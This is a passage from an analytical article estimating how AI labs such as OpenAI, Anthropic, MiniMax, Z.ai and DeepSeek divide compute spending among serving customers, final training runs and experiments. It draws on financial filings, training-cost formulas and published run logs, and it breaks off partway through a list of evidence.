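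The $1.8 billion figure for inference was probably too low. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2024 was 40%, which implies about $2.2 billion of serving costs on revenue of $3.7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting together. The $5 billion for R&D stays the same because Epoch AI added up the R&D lines rather than subtracting serving costs from a total, but the R&D share falls from 74% to 69% with the $2.2 billion figure or 68% with the $2.4 billion figure.

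### Free users

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute. They base this on a report that the company spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for all inference.

It isn't clear where OpenAI records this cost. Press reports put its sales and marketing spending at $300 million for all of 2024 and $2 billion for just the first half of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues explain the jump by supposing that the later figure includes inference for free users. The audited accounts give this some support, since they show sales and marketing spending growing fivefold in 2025 while revenue grew about 3.5-fold. But they also show that this spending was $1.11 billion in 2024, so the jump was smaller than the press reports implied.

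The payments to Microsoft are harder to reconcile with counting free users under sales and marketing. OpenAI paid Microsoft only $527 million under that heading, compared with roughly $4 billion of compute for free users. If the accounts do put free users there, most of their requests must have run on other companies' chips. Otherwise, OpenAI must have recorded a large part of the cost somewhere else, perhaps in cost of revenue or even in R&D.

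Subtracting only the cost of serving paying users from a lab's total compute spending overstates its R&D compute, because the cost of serving free users stays in the remainder. For OpenAI, that cost is about $4 billion, which would raise an $8.3 billion estimate of R&D compute by almost half. This error doesn't arise when a lab reports R&D compute on its own line, provided the lab hasn't included the cost of free users in it.

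### Models that partners serve

A lab's accounts omit the compute that other companies use to run its models. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models to use in its own products, such as Copilot, and to sell to businesses through its cloud. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference in 2024 excludes what Microsoft spent running these models. It thinks Microsoft's cost was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more.

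The omission is harmless in a budget for OpenAI, since Microsoft paid for the chips and OpenAI couldn't have used them for experiments. But it matters in estimates that start from the number of chips running OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's compute bill doesn't include some of those chips.

Labs that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an extreme case because other companies can serve those models. For example, the American company Fireworks serves Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A lab like Moonshot can have many users and a small serving bill. Its high R&D share would then be partly due to other companies running its models, and wouldn't prove that the lab does unusually many experiments.

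Payments between partners can also be mistaken for serving costs. OpenAI gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to press reports that neither company has confirmed. Sevilla and colleagues leave this share out of their margins because it divides the profits and doesn't pay for running models, but they note that normal accounting would include it in cost of revenue. In Zitron's earlier leak, the payments total $866 million for the first nine months of 2025. If OpenAI counted them in its $7.5 billion cost of revenue, at most about $6.6 billion of that was for compute.

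### Estimating serving compute from a margin

When a company gives its revenue and a profit margin but no serving cost, an analyst can work backward:

Serving compute = revenue × (1 − margin)

If the margin is an ordinary gross margin, the formula just gives the cost of revenue, because gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost. For MiniMax, with a margin of 17.9% in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $116.6 million, the formula gives $95.7 million, which is its cost of sales apart from rounding. The method therefore works only if the costs deducted to calculate the margin include all of the lab's serving compute and little else.

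Using the wrong margin can understate the cost of serving customers, as OpenAI's 2025 figures show. Muppidi reports a "compute margin" of about 70% in October, up from about 52% at the end of 2024, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. Applying 70% to the year's revenue of $13.07 billion gives only $3.9 billion of serving compute, because this margin counts only the cost of serving paying users. The audited accounts imply a gross margin of 43% and a cost of $7.5 billion. The Decoder reports an adjusted gross margin of 33%, which gives $8.8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues used that margin for their estimate.

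Their figures for serving and R&D add up to about $17 billion in compute spending. Subtracting the $3.9 billion from that total would put R&D compute at $13 billion instead of $8.3 billion.

Margins at different companies may not be comparable either. Sacra says that when customers buy through a cloud partner such as Amazon, Anthropic records everything they pay as revenue and the partner's share as an expense. OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Suppose a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20 and serving costs $25. A lab that books only its $80 has a margin of 69%, and the formula returns the correct $25. A lab that books the full $100 and deducts the partner's $20 as a cost of revenue has a margin of 55%, and the formula returns $45, almost twice the actual compute cost.

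### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which makes R&D 60% of the total. The R&D figure is The Information's number for what Anthropic spent on training its models. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Both figures came from projections that Anthropic made in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative.

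Anthropic's later stock-market filing can be used to check the sum of the two numbers. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, and $2.334 billion of that in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Third-quarter spending was therefore about $2.0 billion. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was about $3.4 billion. If spending rose every quarter, the last quarter of 2025 fell between those two figures, and the full-year total was between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion is within that range.

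This is good evidence for the total but no evidence for the split. If the 40% margin were calculated after deducting cloud partners' fees, for instance, $2.7 billion would be too high for serving compute, and the total would match partly by luck.

### Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

The cost of serving customers is hardest to remove in the case of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's compute costs include training new models as well as serving customers. Lorica, EconoTimes and Sacra all describe the filing without splitting these costs by use.

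Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra warns against reading the second figure as a gross margin of 52%, because the spending covers more than customers' requests. But if this spending includes all serving compute, serving can't have cost more than 48 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter, or 55 cents over the half-year.

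Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published in the week of the filing, gives a much higher margin in its headline, but the newsletter's public summary doesn't define it. The figure can't be the margin after subtracting all compute costs, which was 45% for the half-year, or the operating margin, which Lorica gives as 8% for the second quarter. It is most likely the margin on serving customers before training costs, but it is unclear which months it covers and how it accounts for free users and partners' fees.

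The table applies the formula to the half-year with three possible margins.

| Assumed margin | Serving compute | Left for everything else | Share of the compute line left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 73% |
| 70% | $4.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 45% |
| 60% | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |

All three rows are illustrations. Only the first uses a reported margin, and the definition of that margin is too uncertain to treat $6.5 billion as an estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute. Each percentage point of margin changes the remainder by about $163 million. At a margin of 45%, nothing would be left for research or training, so Anthropic's 40% margin from 2025 can't be used to calculate serving compute in this period. Either serving had become much cheaper relative to revenue, or the 2025 margin was calculated after subtracting costs that are listed elsewhere in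 the filing.

The remainder would also include costs other than R&D compute. If the margin covers only paying customers, as OpenAI's compute margin does, the remainder would include the cost of serving free users. If free users took 45% of Anthropic's serving compute, the middle of the range for OpenAI, total serving compute in the first row would rise from $2.4 billion to $4.4 billion and the remainder would fall to $4.5 billion. Anthropic's free users probably take a smaller share, since the company sells mainly to businesses. The remainder would also include AI use by office staff and any infrastructure unrelated to research, and the final training runs still have to be subtracted from it.

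Partners' fees have the opposite effect if the margin deducts them, because the formula then overstates serving compute and leaves too little for R&D. An analyst who finds the margin's definition should check how it treats both free users and partners' fees, because the two errors could roughly cancel or one could be much larger.

Estimates of growth are just as sensitive to the assumed margin. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 78%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. If the margin was 85% in both quarters, the spending left after serving customers nearly doubled, from $3.8 billion to $7.3 billion, but if it was 60%, that remainder more than tripled, from $0.9 billion to $3.1 billion. The margin may also have changed between the quarters, since Anthropic cut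 some prices.

Higher chip costs explain part of the increase. Anthropic attributed the decline in its operating margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. Its chip-hours therefore grew more slowly than its spending. An analyst estimating how many more experiments the company could run would have to adjust for price before comparing the two quarters.

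## Removing the cost of final training runs

After subtracting serving compute from the total, an analyst still has to subtract the cost of released models' final training runs. Labs rarely publish this cost, so outsiders estimate it either from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the amount of arithmetic the training needed. Both methods can easily be wrong by a factor of two. These errors usually matter less than errors in serving compute, because final runs seem to be a fairly small part of R&D compute. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost $1 billion instead of $500 million, the remainder would be $4 billion instead of $4.5 billion, a difference of 11%.

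### Counting chips and hours

The simpler method prices the chips as if the lab had rented them for this run alone:

Cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in its estimate for OpenAI, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of arithmetic operations. It estimated the number of chips from satellite images of Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate, and it thought the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The low and high inputs in the table are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, so it saw an 80% chance that the true value was between them.

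| Input | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits quantities that analysts know only to within a factor of two or three, because it differs from both values by the same factor.

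The lowest and highest costs in the table are too extreme to use as a range. They require all three inputs to be low or all three to be high, and if the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall below their 10th percentiles is one in a thousand. It is more reasonable to assume that each input follows a log-normal distribution, in which a value twice the midpoint is as likely as a value half of it. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are then about $205 million and $750 million.

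This method charges the whole cluster to the run. If OpenAI used some of those chips for experiments during the same months, or began training before all of them were working, $390 million is too high.

### Counting arithmetic

Outsiders know little about most clusters, but developers of open models often publish a model's size and the amount of training data. Those two numbers are enough to estimate the training FLOP. The formula given earlier converts that estimate to dollars using a chip's peak speed, utilization and hourly price.

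Denain and Wu assume that labs train on H800s with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They set utilization for pre-training at 15% to 35% and the price of a chip at $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, which gives geometric midpoints of 23% and $2.12. At those midpoints, one chip performs about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so 10²⁴ FLOP cost $2.6 million.

Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, is a convenient example. Its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), states that the model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23 trillion tokens.

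1. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is 6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Dividing by 8.2 × 10¹⁷ gives 5.4 million chip-hours.
3. At $2.12 per hour, the run cost about $11.5 million.

The easiest mistake is to count all of a model's parameters instead of only those each token uses. GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a small fraction of its 355 billion parameters. Counting all of them would put the cost of the final training run at $127 million, more than half of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year.

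The $11.5 million estimate is probably somewhat low. The six-operations rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the length of the passage, and the calculation omits post-training. In post-training, Z.ai trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, then trained a single model on their answers.

Applying this method to GPT-4.5 gives a much lower cost than counting chips does. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but marks the estimate as low-precision. At the midpoints, that much compute costs about $166 million. If both the FLOP estimate and the midpoint cluster estimate of 185 million chip-hours are right, utilization was only about 10%. The low end of the cluster estimate, 40,000 chips for 90 days, fits better because it implies 21% utilization.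 Alternatively, the FLOP estimate could be too low, since the midpoint cluster would have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilization.

Epoch AI's own figures vary similarly. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training as an illustration, but a note to the article gives an expected cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

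### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The formula is easier to check against DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, because the lab published its chip-hours as well as the size of the model and its training data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Denain and Wu's midpoints, pre-training should have taken 4.0 million H800-hours, but it took 2.66 million.

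Most of the gap comes from the number format. DeepSeek trained the model with FP8, which stores numbers less precisely so that chips can process them faster. For models trained this way, Denain and Wu raise the peak speed to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The formula then gives 2.63 million hours, about 1% below the true figure. The match is this close partly by luck, because the assumed range for utilization is wide. But an analyst who didn't know about FP8 would have overstated the cost by half.

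*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and estimated 2.5 million chip-hours, fairly close to DeepSeek's total of 2.8 million for all stages. But it estimated the cost at $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mainly because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour.

DeepSeek's figure covers 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million. According to the technical report, this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It therefore leaves out the work on DeepSeek-V2, the earlier model in which the lab tested two main parts of V3's design. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's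 reasoning in post-training, and developing that model was a separate expense.

People often repeat the number without mentioning what it excludes. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives $5.6 million as the estimated cost of training DeepSeek-V3 and calls the model significantly more cost-efficient than GPT-4, for which it gives $50–100 million. The comparison is fair only if the GPT-4 range also covers just the final run, and neither number is the full cost of developing the model. An analyst who mistook $5.6 million for DeepSeek's whole R&D compute budget and subtracted the final run would wrongly conclude that the lab spent nothing on experiments. If DeepSeek's final runs took between 10% and 23% of its R&D compute, as Denain and Wu found at other companies, that budget would be $25 million to $58 million.

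In June 2025, Fortune (2025) similarly reported that MiniMax-M1 had been 200 times less expensive to train than GPT-4. According to systems-analysis.ru, MiniMax estimated that it spent $534,700 on 512 H800s over about three weeks, but this covered only reinforcement learning. MiniMax had already paid to pre-train the underlying model. The 200-fold figure therefore compares the cost of one stage of training M1 with the cost of training all of GPT-4.

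### Adding up a year of runs

Several of a company's released models may share one base model, the product of a single pre-training run. To estimate the company's total spending on final runs, Denain and Wu count the cost of the base model once and add only the cost of the further training that each version received. MiniMax-M1, for example, builds on the base model from the MiniMax-01 family, so its reinforcement learning adds about half a million dollars to MiniMax's total. Counting the base model again would overstate that total by millions of dollars.

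The analyst also has to match models to the right year of spending, since a lab pays for training some months before it releases the model. Epoch AI allows a lag of about one quarter, as do Denain and Wu. Both compare OpenAI's 2024 spending with models it released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. Epoch AI calls this a rough heuristic.

The lag greatly changes OpenAI's result because the company trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it in February 2025. The other OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, together come to about $100 million when Denain and Wu's midpoints are applied to the middle of Epoch AI's FLOP ranges. Without the lag, GPT-4.5 would be excluded and final runs would appear to take 2% of OpenAI's R&D compute instead of about 10%.

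The remaining problem is to combine many uncertain inputs. Denain and Wu use a Monte Carlo simulation, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random utilization and a random price from log-normal distributions, with the ends of the assumed ranges as the 10th and 90th percentiles.
2. For any model whose developer published too little, also draw a random number of FLOP.
3. Calculate the cost of every model with these values and add up the costs.
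4. Repeat this 50,000 times. The middle result is the estimate, and the range that contains the central 90% of results is the 90% interval.

In each repetition, Denain and Wu apply the same utilization and price to all models, reasoning that these depend mostly on market conditions and the period. This widens the interval, because if each model had its own random values, high and low draws would tend to cancel out. With five models of equal cost, the 90% interval for the total would extend a factor of about 1.4 on either side of the midpoint with separate values, compared with about 2 with shared values. The cautious choice of shared values seems right, because a mistaken assumption about how well H800s perform would affect every model trained on them.

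### Results for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI published its estimate for OpenAI in October 2025. Denain and Wu added the two Chinese companies in March 2026. The dollar amounts for final runs and the remainder follow from the shares.

| Company | Period of spending | Release dates of models counted | R&D compute | Final runs | Share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
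| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

At all three companies, final runs took well under half of R&D compute. This conclusion is least likely to change for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run total, so the estimate depends largely on one uncertain run. But replacing the $390 million estimate for GPT-4.5 with the $166 million from the FLOP method lowers the final-run share to about 5%, and using the extreme value of $1.19 billion raises it only to about 26%. The amortization period for the $5 billion also matters little, since a total of $4 billion would make the share 12%.

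### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax's share is much less certain because a large part of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator. The company did not publish enough information to calculate the model's training FLOP precisely. Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their most commercially important models.

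Excluding the Hailuo models reduces the share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, or about half to twice the estimate. The interval would be about as wide if only utilization and price were uncertain and the FLOP were known exactly.

As Denain and Wu point out, 12.2% is a lower bound. They removed Hailuo's final run but could not remove the experiments behind it, so the $141 million still includes them. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the rest of the company would have spent about $95 million, and final runs would have taken about 18% of that. At the high end, if Hailuo 02's final run cost $51 million and the other models cost what Denain and Wu estimate, final runs would have taken 48% of the company's R&D compute. MiniMax therefore probably spent most of its R&D compute on work other than final runs, but an even split is possible.

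The $141 million is also puzzling because Epoch AI's spending breakdown shows $142 million for only nine months, and a full year that includes the last quarter of 2024 should have cost more. If that quarter cost $30 million, MiniMax's share would fall from 22.6% to about 19%.

### Z.ai's hardware and the choice of window

Z.ai's R&D total covers only the fees it paid other companies for compute. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its prospectus doesn't separate out the research part of that cost. The final-run estimate covers all computation regardless of who owned the chips, so the omission makes the final runs' share of the total look too high. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. If its own hardware added 10% to the total, the share would fall to 11.2%.

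More seriously, Z.ai's result depends heavily on which models fall inside the window. GLM-4.5, released in the last quarter of the window, accounts for around two-fifths of the final-run total. GLM-4-Plus, released in August 2024, falls just before the window starts. Epoch AI's list of large models puts it at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $94 million at the midpoints.

Without the one-quarter lag, the calculation would include GLM-4-Plus instead of GLM-4.5, and final runs would take about half of Z.ai's R&D compute rather than an eighth. The estimate of GLM-4-Plus's training compute is imprecise and may be far too high, since it is eight times the FLOP of the model Z.ai released a year later. If the run did happen, most of the spending on it probably came before July 2024, so excluding it is correct. But Z.ai trains only one or two large models in a year, so an average over several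 years would be more reliable.

### Spending, FLOP and unreleased models

All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs' share of the FLOP is larger. If final runs have twice the utilization of experiments, they account for about 18% of the FLOP at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. They would account for more than half only if their utilization were more than 3.4 times that of experiments at MiniMax and more than 9 times at OpenAI.

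The R&D total is what the company paid, while the cost of final runs is calculated from an assumed market price. If MiniMax rented its chips for $1.50 an hour, pricing its final runs at $2.12 overstates their share of the total by about 40%.

The remainder still includes the cost of training models that a lab never releases or releases after the window closes. If OpenAI had trained a second model as expensive as GPT-4.5 in 2024 and never released it, counting that run as a final run would raise the share of final runs from about 10% to about 18%. A model released just after the window usually has a smaller effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and if that model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the run cost about $26 million, or half a percent of the year's R&D compute.

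Ordinary experiments may make up less of the remainder than expected. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax's earlier base model, describes two of the company's larger ablations. In one, MiniMax trained two versions of a model with 5 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens each, to compare the standard way of relating tokens to one another with one that takes less compute. In the other, it trained two models with 9.3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens each, to compare ways of keeping the numbers inside the network stable. Each comparison would cost about $150,000 at Denain and Wu's midpoints. A hundred of them would cost $15 million, about a seventh of MiniMax's $109 million remainder. The rest could include video experiments, reinforcement-learning trials, synthetic data, idle chips and unreleased models.

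### Two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pre-training does, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5% to 20% in the main text of their article but at 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so each reinforcement-learning FLOP would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range.

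For older models the difference hardly matters. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, and DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of its chip-hours. The difference matters more for models with heavy reinforcement learning. If GLM-4.5's reinforcement learning used a tenth as many FLOP as its pre-training, it would add $2.6 million under the main text's range, or $8.3 million under the appendix's, to the $11.5 million.

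The choice could matter for Anthropic's newer models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites that article as putting most of Anthropic's frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and cites a later clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. As one reader replied, the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

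At the midpoints for pre-training, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $260 million. If half of those FLOP were reinforcement learning, the cost would be about $430 million under the main text's range and $1.07 billion under the appendix's. These figures use H800 prices, and newer chips probably do the same work for less. One run of this size would cost between 3% and 11% of the nearly $10 billion that You gives for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Final runs could be a small or fairly large part of a year's compute spending, depending on how many such models Anthropic trained and how efficiently it ran reinforcement learning.

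### Whether followers need fewer experiments

MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider whether catching up is cheaper than leading. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a company behind it can read published papers, hear rumors, study how a rival's model behaves, or train on that model's answers (distillation). Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. If followers can skip much of the search this way, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute.

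There is some direct evidence of such borrowing. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. GLM-4.5 spreads work among its experts with a form of loss-free load balancing, which DeepSeek had used in DeepSeek-V3. But Z.ai, the developer of GLM-4.5, also ran its own tests. It found that deeper networks reasoned better, and it rejected a popular learning-rate schedule that gave worse results in early experiments.

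The shares are weak evidence for the prediction. Z.ai, like MiniMax, was behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share fits the prediction mainly because of Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and estimates this uncertain from only three companies can't support a stronger conclusion.

Even if the difference is real, it could have a cause other than catching up. A competitive model requires a final run of a certain size, whatever the company's budget, so a company with $141 million to spend may have to give a larger share to final runs than one with $5 billion, even if it learns nothing from its rivals.

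The estimates also cover different periods. OpenAI's is for 2024, and in 2026 Epoch AI was still citing it as evidence of how the company divides its R&D compute. OpenAI's R&D compute rose to roughly $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If the final runs in 2025 again cost $500 million in total, they would have made up less than 6% of R&D compute. A comparison for the same year might therefore show a wider gap between OpenAI and the followers, including Z.ai.

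The share may be the wrong thing to compare, because a follower that learns from others can save on final runs as well as on experiments, for example by copying a more efficient design. If both costs fall by the same proportion, the share doesn't change. The dollar amounts fit the catch-up explanation better. Z.ai spent $189 million on R&D compute outside its final runs, about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's $4.5 billion, and by July 2025 it had a model that ranked third among those its developers compared on 12 benchmarks. This doesn't prove that Z.ai saved money by learning from others, since the developers chose the benchmarks and OpenAI was also paying for research on products that Z.ai didn't offer. A better test would be whether a single company, followed over several years, spends more on experiments for each new model as it gets closer to the frontier.

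## Checking the estimate against direct records of compute use

The $4.5 billion estimate for OpenAI's experiments in 2024 was calculated by subtraction, and the company has published no log to confirm it. Other evidence can at least show whether a figure that large is plausible. A few nonprofit and academic developers have published records of all their runs, Facebook's researchers once measured how the company divided its AI infrastructure, and analysts have counted the chips that labs use. None of this evidence shows how a frontier lab divides its research budget, so applying it to one requires some care.

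### Developers that logged every run

One of the earliest logs, examined in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), covers all the training behind a small model that labels the grammar of sentences. Over 172 days, the developers ran 4,789 jobs, which took 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the final run was about 1/2,000 of the total. This ratio is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers can repeat a run thousands of times when it costs less than $200 but not when it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

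BLOOM is a closer comparison. More than a thousand researchers worked on this open model, which they trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, counted 3.46 million GPU-hours for the whole project. The final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours, or 31% of the total. It used 37% of the energy because it ran on Nvidia's A100 chips, while most of the other work ran on the older V100. An A100 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of a V100, and weighting the hours by peak speed raises the final run's share to 51%.

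The choice of which runs count as final affects the result as much as the choice of unit. The developers also released a model with about a billion parameters, which took 14% of the project's energy. Counting it as a final run would raise the final runs' share of energy from 37% to 51%. Small tests were a minor part of the energy used outside the main run. A single trial model with 104 billion parameters took more than a third of that energy, or 23% of the project's total.

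The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has published two logs, which makes it possible to follow one developer over time. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) contains the first, which covers OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. AI2 made 813 development runs, which took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so development took a third of the energy. Six of the models listed under final runs were internal experiments that AI2 never released. Moving them to the development category raises development's share of the energy to 40%.

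Other researchers have misquoted this result. The 2025 paper puts the impact of development at about 50% *of that of training*, or a third of the total, but *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites it for the claim that development runs can make up at least half of the total footprint. Morrison and colleagues made a similar mistake in their later paper on Olmo 3, comparing its 82% development share with "about 50%" of total compute for the earlier models. In GPU-hours, the share doubled from 41% for the earlier models to 82% for Olmo 3.

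They attribute the rise to the added training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The best example is mid-training, in which the model continues to learn from a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. The final mid-training runs took only 62,000 GPU-hours, but testing data mixtures and recipes took 2.4 million, about 35% of all development. Extra stages can't be the whole explanation, though, because development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3's pre-training alone, well above the 41% for the earlier project.

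| Project | Development share of GPU-hours | Development share of energy | Total GPU-hours ÷ final-run GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model, 2018 | 99.95% | – | 2,000 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 69% | 63% | 3.2 |
| Earlier OLMo models | 41% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | 82% | 81% | 5.6 |

Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's share falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu's company estimates imply. The agreement is encouraging because one figure comes from logged GPU-hours and the other from financial documents. But BLOOM and the earlier OLMo models fall outside the range, so the match depends on using the newest log. Using it is reasonable because Olmo 3 is the only one of these projects with the heavy post-training that frontier labs now do.

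Some differences between open developers and frontier labs should raise a frontier lab's experiment share, while others should lower it. AI2's logs cover one family of models at a time, while OpenAI's R&D budget also pays for video models, abandoned projects and research that may not reach a product for years, which should make its experiment share larger. But about 70% of the development impact for the earlier OLMo models came from work on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the largest models AI2 released. A frontier lab can't run hundreds of experiments at full size, so its experiments may be much smaller relative to its final runs. The logs make a remainder of at least four-fifths plausible, but they aren't enough to establish that OpenAI's is nine-tenths.

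### Splits for whole companies

Logs from open projects contain almost no serving compute, because their developers have few or no users. Older studies of the balance between research and serving relied on measurements of large companies, which disagree widely. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) cites 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference accounted for 80% or more of demand for AI computing. According to Luccioni and colleagues, *Sustainable AI* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that inference produced only about a third of Facebook's machine-learning emissions.

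Much of this disagreement probably arises because the figures cover different things. The 2019 estimates describe demand for computing, while Facebook's figure also includes the emissions from storing and managing data. Adding storage to the total lowers inference's share even if the division of chips between serving and training stays the same.

Wu and colleagues also divided R&D compute between experimentation and training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the ratio they found across Facebook's AI infrastructure as 1 to 2. That would make experiments a third of R&D compute, far below the 90% estimated for OpenAI. But "training" here includes retraining and some further tuning of models' settings. At a frontier lab, most of that tuning would count as experiments.

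Retraining was so important at Facebook because the company mainly used AI for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees. People's interests and the available posts change constantly, so a recommendation model needs new training on recent data to stay useful. A language model developer, by contrast, trains a large base model once and may sell products built on it for a year. Facebook's split from 2021 is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's budget, and even to the current budget of Meta, as Facebook is now called, because the company has since moved heavily into frontier AI.

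Company-wide figures are still hard to use at firms with other large businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google has stated that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. That half includes chips rented to outside customers, who may be training their own models, and chips that run Google's Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports Google DeepMind's research as well as products such as recommendation systems, so an analyst can't tell from this split how much compute DeepMind's experiments use.

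### Scaling up from the final run

Before financial figures were available, analysts often estimated development compute by multiplying the compute for the final run by some factor. Cottier and colleagues used a 90% range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, for the ratio of all development compute to the final run. They applied this ratio to four models, including GPT-4, whose estimated chip cost rose from roughly $40 million for the final run to about $90 million for all development.

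The range rests on four pieces of evidence:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained added 14% to the arithmetic of the main run. This gives a ratio of at least 1.14, which leaves out failed runs and all other experiments.
- Facebook's 1-to-2 ratio implies a factor of 1.5.
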